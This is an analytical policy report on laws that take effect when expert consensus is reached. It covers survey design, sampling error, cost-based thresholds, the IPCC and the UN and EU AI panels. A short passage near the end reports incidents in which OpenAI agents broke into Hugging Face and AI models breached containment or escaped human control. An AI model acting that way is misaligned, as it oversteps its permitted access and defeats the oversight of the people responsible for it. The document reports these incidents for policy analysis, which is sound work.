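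In 2025, Vickers, Cowie and colleagues polled astrobiologists within two weeks of two announcements of possible life, one on the planet K2-18b and the other in a Martian rock. Their paper, *Surveys of the scientific community on possible detection of extraterrestrial life*, reports that 6.6 per cent agreed that scientists had probably found life on K2-18b, and 15.1 per cent said the same of the rock. While 35 per cent strongly disagreed about the planet, only 11 per cent did about the rock. The researchers infer that scientists soften their rejection of a claim more readily than they endorse it. If so, a trigger that counts only people who agree will respond late to growing evidence.

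The team also converted the votes into probabilities, counting "disagree" as 25 per cent, "agree" as 75 per cent and so on. The average probability of life on K2-18b was 28.4 per cent, but other reasonable conversions gave averages from 25.5 to 34.3 per cent, according to the study's supplement. The choice of conversion could therefore determine whether the result met a 30 per cent threshold, so a trigger that depends on probabilities should use ones that experts give directly.

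A centre at Durham University called C-SCOPE now runs these polls. C-SCOPE's *The Centre for Scientific Community Opinion Polling and Evaluation* lists more than 80 institutions as provisional participants for 2024 to 2027, though Linköping University (2025) reported that the project still lacked permanent funding. C-SCOPE's polls so far seem to have covered only COVID-19 and extraterrestrial life. In *Could it be aliens?*, Vickers (2026) includes AI among the subjects on which people often invoke a scientific consensus without good measurements of what scientists think.

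### Luck in small samples

With 6,807 replies, the pilot's margin of sampling error was only 0.6 percentage points either way. Sampling error is the chance difference between how often the people in the sample agree and how often the whole field does. It is much larger in the small panels that most triggers would use.

Imagine that 70 per cent of a large field agrees with a claim, and that the law requires 75 per cent. The organisers choose 50 people at random, and all of them reply. The trigger should stay silent, but it will fire if 38 or more of the 50 happen to agree. The chance of that is

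P(X ≥ 38) = Σ (50 choose k) × 0.7ᵏ × 0.3⁵⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.22

where X is the number who agree and the sum runs from k = 38 to k = 50. A sample of 50 therefore fires wrongly about 22 per cent of the time. For a sample of 500, where at least 375 people would have to agree, the figure is under 1 per cent.

Repeating the poll makes it more likely that the trigger will fire by chance, so a government that wanted it to fire could keep polling until it did. If each sample of 50 has a 22.3 per cent chance of firing the trigger, four independent samples in a year have about a 64 per cent chance of firing it at least once (1 − 0.777⁴).

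One remedy is to require two consecutive readings above the threshold. Another is to pool the year's interviews into one large sample. The table compares the two remedies, assuming that opinion in the field stays the same all year.

| Design | Fires wrongly within the year, if 70% of the field agrees | Fires correctly within the year, if 80% agrees |
|---|---|---|
| One sample of 50 | 22% | 81% |
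| Four samples of 50, any one can fire | 63.5% | Over 99% |
| Four samples of 50, two in a row must pass | 13% | 91% |
| One sample of 200 | 7% | 97% |

The last three designs use the same number of interviews, and the single large sample produces the fewest errors overall. But it gives only one result a year, which is slow if AI systems are improving quickly. A law could get some of the accuracy of a large sample and more frequent results by polling every quarter and using the average of the last four polls, with a faster procedure for emergencies.

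A trigger can also use one threshold for starting restrictions and a lower one for ending them. If exactly 75 per cent of the field agrees, a sample of 50 is about as likely to pass a 75 per cent threshold as to fail it, so restrictions could start and stop from quarter to quarter by chance. If they start at 75 per cent but end only when measured agreement drops below 60, each later reading has less than a 1 per cent chance of ending them while true agreement stays at 75. The drawback is that 65 per cent agreement would keep restrictions in force even though it would not have been enough to introduce them. The water law uses two thirds for both starting and ending restrictions.

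These calculations account only for the chance that a random sample of experts differs from the whole group. They don't apply if the law names every person whose opinion counts and all of them vote. A larger sample also can't correct for people who refuse to answer, or for mistakes that the experts share.

### What each mistake costs

Even with a reliable measure of expert opinion, policymakers still have to decide how sure experts need to be before a policy changes. According to decision theory, that depends on how harmful a false trigger and a missed one would be.

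Let p be the probability that an AI system is dangerous. Let C be the cost of restricting it needlessly, and L the cost of failing to restrict it when it is dangerous, each compared with having made the right choice. Restricting the system is a mistake only if it is safe, so the expected cost of that mistake is (1 − p)C. Leaving it alone is a mistake only if it is dangerous, so the expected cost is pL. Restriction is the better choice when

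pL > (1 − p)C

which rearranges to

p > C/(C + L)

If L is twenty times C, the cut-off is 1/21, or about 5 per cent. Lifting a restriction is worthwhile only when the probability of danger is below the same cut-off, which means the probability of safety must be above L/(C + L).

| Cost of failing to act, compared with acting needlessly | Restrict if the probability of danger is above | Lift restrictions if the probability of safety is above |
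|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 80% | 20% |
| Equal | 50% | 50% |
| 4 times | 20% | 80% |
| 20 times | 4.8% | 95.2% |
| 100 times | 1% | 99% |

When failing to act is a much worse mistake than acting unnecessarily, a trigger for tightening policy may require experts to agree only that the risk is not negligible, while a trigger for loosening it requires them to agree that safety is very likely. The cut-off for consensus is the same in both cases.

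By this standard, the water law is badly drafted. It counts only members who put the probability at 80 per cent or more, which makes sense if restricting developers needlessly would be four times as bad as leaving water supplies exposed. Few legislators would defend that ratio. If leaving supplies exposed were instead twenty times as bad as restricting developers needlessly, all 30 members of the panel described earlier would count as agreeing that the risk is high enough to act on, including the six sceptics at 5 per cent, whereas the actual law counts only the six members at 80 per cent or more.

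The formula gives the cut-off probability for the experts to judge against, but not how many of them have to agree. Adding a two-thirds requirement makes a tightening trigger harder to set off than the formula recommends. If 19 members put the danger at 50 per cent and 11 put it at 1 per cent, the average is 32 per cent, far above a 5 per cent cut-off, yet the 11 would block action. A drafter who accepts the formula might use the average probability, or require a simple majority to tighten and a larger one to loosen.

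A low cut-off has its own problem, because experts may write "5 per cent" when they only mean "unlikely". The median answer on most versions of the 2023 extinction question was 5 per cent, almost exactly the cut-off at twenty to one. A trigger set there might fire for almost any frightening claim, so it would be wise to attach it to modest measures, such as extra testing. Such measures also reduce C, which justifies the low cut-off.

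The main objection to the formula is that C and L are political judgements. C might include the loss of medical advances, profits and researchers' freedom, while L might include deaths, and knowing how AI works gives nobody special authority to weigh them against each other. Two legislators who agree that the chance of danger is 10 per cent can reasonably disagree about what to do. One who thinks L is twenty times C would restrict the system, and one who thinks it is five times C would not, because the cut-off would then be about 17 per cent. Some people would set L so high for human extinction that the cut-off would be practically zero, and the panel's answers would no longer matter.

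The objection is correct, but it applies to every threshold. A legislature that writes "80 per cent" into a law has chosen a ratio of harms, even if nobody calculated it. Legislators could instead debate the ratio openly, put it in the law and ask the panel only for the probability. A later government that cared more about lost medical advances could then change the ratio by a vote, without replacing the experts or disputing their science.

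## How the IPCC states agreement and confidence

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the best-established system for telling governments what scientists agree on, and it has no threshold for agreement. The United Nations set it up in 1988 to review research on the climate, the effects of warming and the possible responses. Its authors discuss the evidence until they can agree on a statement, and they grade their remaining uncertainty in a fixed vocabulary. They don't vote on their findings, as Bommasani explains in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025).

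### What governments control

Governments and observer organisations nominate experts, and an elected bureau chooses the authors from those lists or from other experts known for their publications. Under IPCC procedures (IPCC, 2013), the bureau should aim for a range of scientific views, a balance of regions and of men and women, and a mix of new and experienced authors. For the seventh assessment, now under way, the IPCC appointed 664 authors from more than 100 countries.

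IPCC authors assess existing research, most of it peer-reviewed, and must identify competing views that have significant scientific support. Outside experts review the first draft, then governments and experts review the second. The IPCC later publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' responses, so anyone can look up how they dealt with an objection.

Governments have much less power over the chapters than over the short Summary for Policymakers. They "accept" the chapters as a balanced account without debating individual lines, and the authors remain responsible for the content. They "approve" the summary line by line, in a meeting open to every member government. The summary must be consistent with the chapters. Bommasani says the scientists can veto changes that misrepresent the science, but under the written procedures the lead authors only "should be consulted". After a chapter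 is accepted, its authors can still change it to make it consistent with the summary, but they must list the changes.

A government that dislikes a finding can therefore keep it out of the summary more easily than it can reverse it. Governments also approve the outline before the authors start writing. *Governmental Approval*, a study of this process, reports that some have opposed terms such as "fossil fuel" because oil-producing countries wanted to divert attention from the main causes of climate change.

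An IPCC finding does not automatically change any policy. The procedures require the summary to be relevant to policy but neutral about it. A government can approve a sentence about the danger of warming without having to cut any emissions. Approval still has some force, because negotiators at the UN climate talks are not supposed to reopen the text. But the IPCC has no equivalent of the water law's threshold or its 14-day deadline.

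### Evidence, agreement and confidence

*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out the grading system. IPCC authors first rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency. They separately rate agreement as low, medium or high. The note attaches no percentages to these ratings. Agreement here mainly means agreement in the research literature, so IPCC authors have to interpret papers that take no position, as the volunteers behind the 97 per cent figure did.

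Because the IPCC rates agreement and evidence separately, a government can see when experts agree despite having little evidence. An IPCC author would probably grade the astrobiologists' belief in life beyond Earth as "high agreement, limited evidence".

Authors then combine the two ratings into one of five levels of confidence, from very low to very high. Confidence rises with both evidence and agreement, but there is no formula for setting it, and the note allows the same pair of ratings to lead to different levels. If agreement is low and evidence limited, authors report only the two ratings. They are also told not to treat confidence as a probability, so a law that required "high confidence" would leave a court to work out what that meant.

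Where the evidence allows, authors can instead state a likelihood, which is defined numerically. The last column below applies the 5 per cent cut-off, based on the assumption that failing to act is twenty times as bad as acting needlessly.

| Term | Probability | Is it above 5 per cent? |
|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Yes |
| Very likely | 90–100% | Yes |
| Likely | 66–100% | Yes |
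| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Yes |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | Unclear |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | Unclear |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | No |

Dangers with probabilities of 8 per cent and 2 per cent are both "very unlikely", but only the first justifies restrictions under this cut-off. The scale therefore works badly for a trigger that responds to small chances of disaster, though it works well for one that requires a claim to be probable. Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer authors with enough information to give a numerical range or a full distribution, and a trigger for rare disasters would need one or the other.

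The IPCC's best-known finding, from its 2013 report, is that human influence was "extremely likely" to have been the dominant cause of warming since the mid-twentieth century. The world warmed by roughly 0.6 to 0.7°C between 1951 and 2010. The report estimated that natural influences such as the sun and volcanoes had probably contributed no more than 0.1°C of warming or cooling, and the climate's internal variability no more than that either. Because several methods supported the conclusion and the literature largely agreed, the report could state a probability. It used "extremely likely", an addition to the IPCC's standard likelihood terms, which means at least 95 per cent.

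The IPCC had called a similar claim "likely" in 2001 and "very likely" in 2007. A law with a 90 per cent threshold would have taken effect in 2007, and one with a 95 per cent threshold in 2013. In 2021 the IPCC called it "unequivocal" that humans had warmed the planet, without giving a probability. The guidance note lets authors state a finding as fact when the evidence is overwhelming.

The IPCC kept the 2010 guidance for its sixth assessment, which included the 2021 report. In March 2026, during the current cycle, it postponed the review of its wider principles and procedures that is supposed to take place every five years.

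The note also warns that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it. It suggests that authors write down their own estimates before any discussion, much like the first round of a Delphi study. But it doesn't require them to do this or to publish their estimates, so a reader can't tell whether "very likely" reflects thirty similar estimates or a compromise between two opposing groups.

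### How readers understand the terms

A fixed vocabulary helps only if readers understand it as the IPCC intends. In experiments published in 2009, the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues asked members of the public what probabilities they thought IPCC sentences expressed. Their answers for terms such as "very likely" and "very unlikely" were closer to 50 per cent than the IPCC intended, and also varied with their views on climate change. Giving people the IPCC's definitions did not solve the problem, but printing the numbers beside the words helped.

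These were ordinary readers, and officials who use the reports every day may do better. The result is still a good reason to state a trigger in numbers, because a minister who opposes a restriction could otherwise read "likely" as barely more than a 50% chance.

### Does consensus hide the worst cases?

In 2007 the climate scientist Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues argued that the search for consensus had led the IPCC to neglect extreme outcomes. Their main example was sea level. That year's IPCC report projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s, but the range left out any future acceleration in ice-sheet flow because the models of the time could not estimate it reliably. The report said that 59 centimetres was not an upper limit, but a coastal planner could easily have used the range and missed the warning.

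The critics argue that authors can most easily agree on what they can calculate, which may not include what matters most. Bommasani notes that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks, so a panel on AI that published only its points of agreement might omit the possibility of catastrophe.

The 2010 guidance partly addresses the criticism by encouraging authors to describe unlikely outcomes with severe effects and quantify them if possible. The ice-sheet study that used Cooke's method went further by requiring each expert to give a 95% quantile, so the result includes the high end of the range whether or not the experts agree about it.

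Keynyn Brysse and colleagues argued in 2013 that scientists tend to "err on the side of least drama". Researchers value restraint and expect criticism for exaggerating, so they may understate alarming results. If so, a panel asked about AI risks would respond too late, even without pressure from governments or companies.

The IPCC has also overstated danger. Its 2007 assessment wrongly stated that the Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. One error in a report of thousands of pages does not refute a general tendency towards caution, but it makes it risky for a drafter to lower the threshold on the assumption that experts always understate danger.

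The glacier error helped prompt a 2010 review of the IPCC by the InterAcademy Council, an association of the world's science academies. The review found that the process was successful overall, but that some authors had expressed high confidence in statements with little evidence. In response, the IPCC used its 2010 guidance to ask authors for a "traceable account" of the evidence and agreement behind each key finding. It also set up groups to draft a conflict-of-interest policy and improve its management, and it now has a protocol for correcting errors. A panel whose findings changed the law would need all of these safeguards from the start.

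### The International AI Safety Report

Three projects have tried to create something like the IPCC for AI. Governments commissioned the first, the International AI Safety Report, at the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023. Yoshua Bengio led the 96 experts who wrote the 2025 edition. They included an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the European Union, the UN and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. A second edition followed in February 2026.

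Under the report's rules, summarised in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the writers should work towards consensus, explain where and why experts disagree, and note dissenting views where differences remain. One advantage over a survey is that experts can dispute a question as well as answer it. Thomas Dietterich, who refused to answer the 2023 survey because he rejected its premises, is a named contributor to the 2025 report.

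But the rules provide only for describing agreement, not for measuring it. In a passage that Bommasani quotes, the 2025 edition reports a "high-level consensus" that people should judge the risks of openly released AI by how much danger it adds to what already exists, known as marginal risk. The passage doesn't give the share of experts who agree. Bommasani, who contributed to that edition, considers the report the best available synthesis of the evidence but thinks forming a consensus is a separate job.

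### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. According to the United Nations, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied for the panel's 40 seats. Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026) reports that the General Assembly approved the Secretary-General's proposed list in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay voting against.

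No country may have more than two members on the panel. The panel's report lists two from the United States and two from China, the countries whose companies develop almost all the leading general-purpose AI systems. This limit makes it hard for either country to dominate, but it may also leave the panel with too few people who have worked on the most advanced systems, unless members from other countries have done so.

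The UN does not review or approve the panel's findings, which protects panel members from the line-by-line bargaining that climate scientists face. But because no government has accepted the text, a government can disown a finding it dislikes more easily than one it had approved.

In its preliminary report, published in July, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes the report as "a broad consensus among its members" and adds that no member is expected to endorse every point. It also refers to the members' "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", presumably meaning "unanimous". The report does not state how many members support any particular finding.

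The executive summary also states its findings without graded confidence or likelihood. For example, it warns that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Two experts who put the chance of such outcomes at 1 per cent and 60 per cent could both accept that sentence, so their agreement would not show a legislator whether either estimate exceeded a 5 per cent cut-off.

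Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, object that the panel has smoothed over the disagreement it has a mandate to document. They want it to say what threshold it uses for consensus, how it treats minority views and how confident it is in each conclusion. They overstate their case slightly by quoting the disclaimer as "no member endorses every point", which would mean that every member rejects something.

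The panel does record uncertainty in the research, listing seven areas where it can't yet draw confident conclusions, including how far AI makes it easier for terrorists to create a pandemic. It also reports that forecasts of AI's effect on the economy differ by a factor of ten or more, and cites a survey of economists, AI researchers and forecasters that measured the disagreement. The panel could ask its own 40 members similar questions and publish the answers.

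### The NeurIPS proposal

Bommasani wants NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, to organise consensus on AI policy. More than 16,000 people attended the conference in person in 2024. The proposal, which predates the UN panel, includes three trials: a year-round working group, a track for papers that try to resolve disputes, and public debates with surveys before and after.

Only the surveys would measure agreement, and the proposal does not specify who would receive them or what result would count as consensus. Conference attendance is a poor basis for a panel because it depends on having a paper, a travel budget and a visa. Many attendees also work for AI companies, which pay for much of the conference. Bommasani thinks rules like those NeurIPS uses for reviewing papers could manage this conflict of interest. Those rules might be enough for a survey, but reviewers decide whether a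 paper is accepted, while attendees' votes could affect how their employers are regulated.

Bommasani answers the objection that AI researchers disagree too much by arguing that people who disagree about the danger can still agree on how to measure it, and suggests first seeking agreement on which tests of AI systems are reliable enough for laws to use. This is a sensible place to begin because a law that relies on test results needs agreement on the tests, which is much easier to get than agreement that superintelligence would be safe.

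### Keeping up with AI

The IPCC publishes a full assessment every five to seven years, and the current cycle began in July 2023. Governments have repeatedly failed to agree on when its three main reports should appear. Some want all three in time for a UN review of climate action in 2028. Others, including India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia, want at least some of them later (Carbon Brief, *Q&A*, 2026). *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists four options, the slowest of which would deliver the last report in July 2029. On 4 December 2026, governments agreed on a budget for 2027 but postponed the timing decision again, until March (Carbon Brief, *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks*, 2026).

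AI changes too quickly for that six-year schedule. The UN panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. Even at the slower rate, the length would increase more than a thousandfold in six years. The trend may not hold for that long, but a finding from the start of the cycle would still be out of date by the end. At the same rates, the tasks would become three to eight times longer between annual reports.

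Working quickly has a drawback too, because it leaves less time for review. The UN panel held its first meeting on 3 March 2026 and released its preliminary report on 1 July, about 17 weeks later. The IPCC's two main reviews together normally take at least 14 weeks, which would have left the panel about three weeks to write the report. The United Nations (2026) expects a fuller report in 2027.

A trigger needs answers on a few precise claims, which a panel can update much faster than a survey of the whole field. The members could review the evidence thoroughly once a year and answer again within weeks of an important test result. The law should fix this schedule in advance, because governments may be able to delay a finding even if they can't change it.

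## Laws that already act on expert judgement

Some laws attach consequences to what experts conclude, although the IPCC's findings change no law by themselves. In the United States, an expert judgement can exempt a food ingredient from government approval, require a cancer warning or make insurers pay for a medical test. In the European Union, a panel of scientists can send regulators a formal alert about a dangerous AI model.

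### Food ingredients that experts consider safe

A company that wants to put a new additive in American food normally needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Since 1958 the law has made an exception, known as GRAS ("generally recognized as safe"), for any substance that qualified experts generally recognise as safe for its intended use. According to the law firm Haynes Boone, a GRAS substance falls outside the legal definition of a food additive, so it needs no prior approval. The rule works much like a loosening trigger, because expert agreement removes a regulatory requirement.

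A history of safe use can be enough for an ingredient that was common in food before 1958. For a newer ingredient, the company needs scientific evidence that the use is safe, and the main evidence has to be generally available, usually in published studies. A secret study cannot establish general recognition by itself, however good it is, because most experts have never seen it. The law doesn't require a poll or set a percentage of experts who must agree. They don't have to be unanimous, but a genuine dispute among them defeats the claim.

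In practice the company decides whether its own ingredient qualifies, and it doesn't have to tell the FDA. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Pew Study Details Conflicts of Interest in Food Additives Safety Reviews* (2013) summarises research by Tom Neltner and colleagues on who made 451 of these decisions between 1997 and 2012. Employees of the manufacturer made 22 per cent of them, employees of a consulting firm the manufacturer had selected made 13 per cent, and panels chosen on the manufacturer's behalf made 64 per cent. At least one of the same ten people sat on 225 of the 290 panels.

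A panel that a company picks and pays can show only that the company found some experts who agree, even if those ten were excellent toxicologists in a field that may not have many. The 451 cases were also ones that companies chose to report to the FDA, so they provide no evidence about the determinations that companies didn't report.

A company that does submit a notice can later ask the FDA to stop evaluating it, with no regulatory consequences (Gibson Dunn, *FDA Proposes Mandatory GRAS Notification for Food Substances*, 2026). Of the 1,215 notices resolved so far, 231 ended with the FDA ceasing to evaluate them. Some companies may have had innocent reasons for withdrawing, but the FDA's reasons for wanting reform include products that stayed on the market after the notices were withdrawn, and some companies' inadequate safety analyses (Holland & Knight, 2026).

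The FDA can challenge an ingredient after it goes on sale, though this may take a long time. In 2015 the agency determined that qualified experts no longer agreed on the safety of partially hydrogenated oils, the main source of artificial trans fat. Evidence linking trans fat to heart disease had been building since the early 1990s. Food law had not required anyone to check in the meantime whether experts still agreed, whereas the water law would have required a new panel to consider the question after a year.

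In August 2026 the FDA proposed to make notification compulsory, a reversal of its long-standing position, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *No More GRAS Self-Affirmations?*. Companies could still start selling an ingredient before notifying the FDA and keep selling it during the review. For ingredients already on sale, they would have a year to file a shorter notice without the underlying safety data. A company that ignored the rule would risk moving up the FDA's list for later review. The public can comment until 9 December 2026, and Arnall Golden Gregory's *Self-GRAS No More?* predicts a significant legal challenge if the rule becomes final. Under the proposal, the FDA would learn what is in the food supply and why companies think it is safe, but companies would still choose the experts.

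### A cancer warning that the courts stopped

California's Proposition 65, which voters passed in 1986, requires the state to keep a list of chemicals that cause cancer or harm reproduction. Businesses must warn people before exposing them to a listed chemical, unless the exposure is low enough. One way onto the list is through the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization. If IARC classifies a chemical as a human or animal carcinogen to the standard the law sets, the state has to list it, even if its own scientists disagree.

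In March 2015 a working group of 17 experts at IARC classified glyphosate, the world's most widely used weedkiller, as "probably carcinogenic to humans". The group found limited evidence of cancer in people and sufficient evidence in laboratory animals. IARC's categories describe a hazard, meaning that a substance can cause cancer at some level of exposure. They do not estimate the risk at the levels people encounter. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and most other regulators that assessed glyphosate concluded that it was unlikely to cause cancer.

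When California announced that it would list glyphosate, the manufacturer, Monsanto, sued, arguing among other things that the state had unlawfully delegated its power to a foreign body unaccountable to Californians. The state courts rejected this argument, and the listing took effect in July 2017. The outcome is encouraging for laws that rely on outside scientists, although the case concerned one state's constitution and a policy that voters had approved directly.

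Glyphosate stayed on the list, but federal courts stopped California from requiring businesses to warn people about it. A judge blocked the warning in February 2018, before businesses had to start using it, and in November 2023 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld a permanent ban on enforcing the requirement for glyphosate. Under the First Amendment, governments can more easily compel a business to make a statement that is "purely factual and uncontroversial" than one that isn't. Two of the three appeals judges held that the glyphosate warning failed this test, because it implied that glyphosate causes cancer when most regulators thought otherwise. They also rejected a version California had proposed that mentioned the disagreement.

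The disagreement between IARC and other bodies was enough to count against the warning, so the majority did not need to decide which scientists were right. The disagreement counted even though different judges on the same court had found a year earlier that the EPA's conclusion about cancer lacked adequate support.

A US law requiring AI developers to publish a warning whenever a panel found their systems dangerous might fail in the same way if other experts disagreed. High measured agreement across a broad panel would help the government argue that the warning was uncontroversial. The water law avoids this problem because it restricts what developers sell and doesn't dictate what they tell customers.

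### When a grade obliges insurers to pay

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 requires most private health insurers to cover certain preventive services at no charge to the patient. These include any service that the US Preventive Services Task Force, a group of 16 volunteer experts, grades A or B. The grade depends on the size of the service's net benefit and how certain the task force is about it. An A means high certainty that the benefit is substantial. Insurers have at least a year after the grade is issued before they must pay.

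Congress agreed to be bound by the task force's recommendations in general, but while writing the law it made an exception for one it disliked. In November 2009 the task force had stopped recommending routine mammograms for women in their forties, which caused an outcry. Under the Act, insurers must therefore disregard the breast cancer screening recommendations issued "in or around November 2009", which left the earlier, more generous advice in force.

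The courts later considered who controls the task force. Braidwood Management, a Texas company, objected on religious grounds to insurance that covered HIV-prevention drugs, which the task force had graded A. It also argued that the task force's members held too much power for people not nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate. In *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management*, decided in June 2025, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against the company. The majority reasoned that the members do not need Senate confirmation because the health secretary supervises them. The secretary can dismiss them at will, and can review and block their recommendations before they take effect.

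The ruling preserved free preventive care by making the experts less independent. The statute requires the members and their recommendations to be independent and, "to the extent practicable, not subject to political pressure", but the majority did not think this prevented the secretary from supervising them. Within two weeks the secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., postponed the task force's next meeting. He had already replaced every member of the committee whose vaccine recommendations insurers must also cover.

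If any federal consensus trigger lets a panel's vote change the law, the panel's members may count as government officers under the Constitution. In that case, either a senior official must be able to overrule them or the Senate must confirm them. Confirming a panel of 30 would be slow and political. Supervision by an official is simpler, but the official could block a finding or dismiss the people likely to make it.

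### The EU's scientific panel on AI

The EU's AI Act sets rules for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, with stricter ones for models that pose "systemic risk". The European Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office. A scientific panel of independent experts advises the office and can send it a "qualified alert" about a model.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the panel's procedures. The European Commission chooses up to 60 experts from those who answer a public call, for renewable two-year terms. At least four fifths must come from EU countries, Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein, with no more than three from any one of these countries. Members cannot work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence, and they must publish a declaration of interests. The regulation does not clearly cover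 members whose employers have such contracts, which could matter because developers often pay outside organisations to test their models.

In June 2026 the European Commission appointed all 60 members of the panel, of whom 49 come from the EU, Norway or Iceland. Most work in universities, and the panel covers law and social science as well as computing. The chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies catastrophic risks from AI at Cambridge. Other members include Yoshua Bengio; Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI; and Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. Several of the best-known members have spent years warning about advanced AI, so a developer that received an alert might well complain about the selection.

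*Article 90* in the European Commission's online edition of the Act allows the panel to issue an alert when it has "reason to suspect" that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk. The alert must describe the facts and give reasons. Suspicion is a much lower standard than the 80 per cent probability in the water law, but it suits an alert, which is only a request for regulators to investigate.

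An alert needs a simple majority of the panel's members, which means 31 votes if all 60 seats are filled. As in the water law, members who don't vote count against it. The regulation also requires the panel to adopt rules on voting "through silence procedure", a common EU method in which a proposal passes unless members object by a deadline. Members who didn't respond would then in effect vote yes. The regulation doesn't specify whether the panel may use this method for alerts, so the panel needs to settle this in its own rules before an alert is proposed.

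Members can request evidence more easily than they can raise an alert. A request for documents from a developer needs the support of 20 members, one third of the total, while an alert needs 31. The AI Office may still refuse the request. If it succeeds, only the member leading the task and two contributors may see the documents, so the other 57 might have to vote on an alert based on what those three tell them.

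The AI Office has two weeks after receiving a complete alert to decide whether to act. The Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains that an alert can lead the Commission to classify a model as a systemic risk, which brings extra duties such as risk assessment and incident reporting. The Commission can also demand information from the developer. Christoph's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026) adds that the Commission can evaluate the model directly, with access to the source code if necessary.

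*Article 93* in the European Commission's edition contains the strongest powers, letting the Commission ask a developer to reduce a risk, restrict sales of a model, or withdraw it. The Commission can require measures against a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", so the panel's suspicion is not enough. A developer that refuses to comply faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the Future of Life Institute's guide to enforcement.

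Under Article 90, the Commission "may" use its powers after an alert but does not have to, and the AI Office can close the alert. Recital 163 in the European Commission's edition states that alerts "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations", but recitals explain a law and cannot override its articles. The regulation requires the office to give the panel reasons when it refuses a request for documents, but not when it closes an alert. Its list of what the panel's secretariat must publish includes opinions and recommendations but does not name alerts, so the public might never learn that a majority of the panel had raised one.

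### The panel's first six months

Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap*, reported that the Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts to monitor models from August 2025, when developers' duties began, until August 2026, when its own enforcement powers would begin. But the Commission didn't appoint the panel until 1 June 2026, so nobody could send an alert for the first ten of those twelve months.

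In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, and the European Commission later began looking into incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. The AI Act scientific panel held a special meeting on 9 October about AI models escaping human control. The Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November, reports that the panel then contributed questions to formal information requests to the two companies. The Commission asked them to list every instance in which a model had breached containment, and to say whether the EU was affected and what they had changed as a result.

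That account mentions no qualified alert, and no alert was publicly known by early December 2026. The panel may have sent one confidentially, but the Commission didn't need one, because it can request information on its own initiative and the incidents were already in the news. An alert would be more useful for a danger that specialists notice before the public does, but the panel has not yet shown that it can raise one in time.

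Even a unanimous alert could not give the Commission powers the Act doesn't grant. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape while a company is still testing them. The Act's rules apply to developers that put a model on the EU market, and a model still being tested may not be on the market yet.

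Staffing is another limit. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff in July. Christoph cites a recommendation of at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose AI by 2030. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), campaigners and researchers have urged EU leaders to follow the information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market.

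### Automatic and discretionary effect

| Law | What the experts judge | What follows | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAS | Whether qualified experts generally recognise a use as safe | The ingredient needs no approval | The FDA, usually after sales begin |
| Proposition 65 | Whether a chemical can cause cancer | The state lists it and businesses must warn people | The courts |
| Preventive care | How large and how certain a service's benefit is | Insurers must pay in full | The health secretary or Congress |
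| EU AI Act | Whether there is reason to suspect a risk from a model | The AI Office decides whether to act | The AI Office |

Under the three American laws, an expert finding has automatic consequences unless somebody intervenes. Companies and patients can therefore predict what will follow from a finding, but opponents also have a strong reason to fight the finding, the experts or the law itself. Monsanto went to court over a listing that California officials had no discretion to refuse, and Braidwood challenged the task force's right to exist in its current form. The EU panel is a less attractive target because its alerts bind nobody, but this also means that a majority of its members could warn of a serious danger without any action being taken.

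The laws also differ in whether they depend on expert agreement. IARC assesses the evidence for a hazard and the task force weighs the evidence on benefits, but neither tries to measure what share of all experts would endorse its judgement. Only GRAS makes agreement in the wider field the legal test, and nobody measures that agreement. The EU regulation counts votes, but only those of members the Commission appointed, and no restriction follows automatically from the count. None of these laws is therefore a precedent for a full consensus trigger.

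A law could combine automatic and discretionary effects. An alert from the EU panel might automatically start an evaluation of the model, while the Commission would still decide whether to restrict or withdraw it and would have to publish its reasons if it chose to do neither. A mistaken alert would then take up some of the developer's time and occupy some of the AI Office's few evaluators, but the office could no longer dismiss a correct alert without examining the model.

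## Herding and shared errors within a panel

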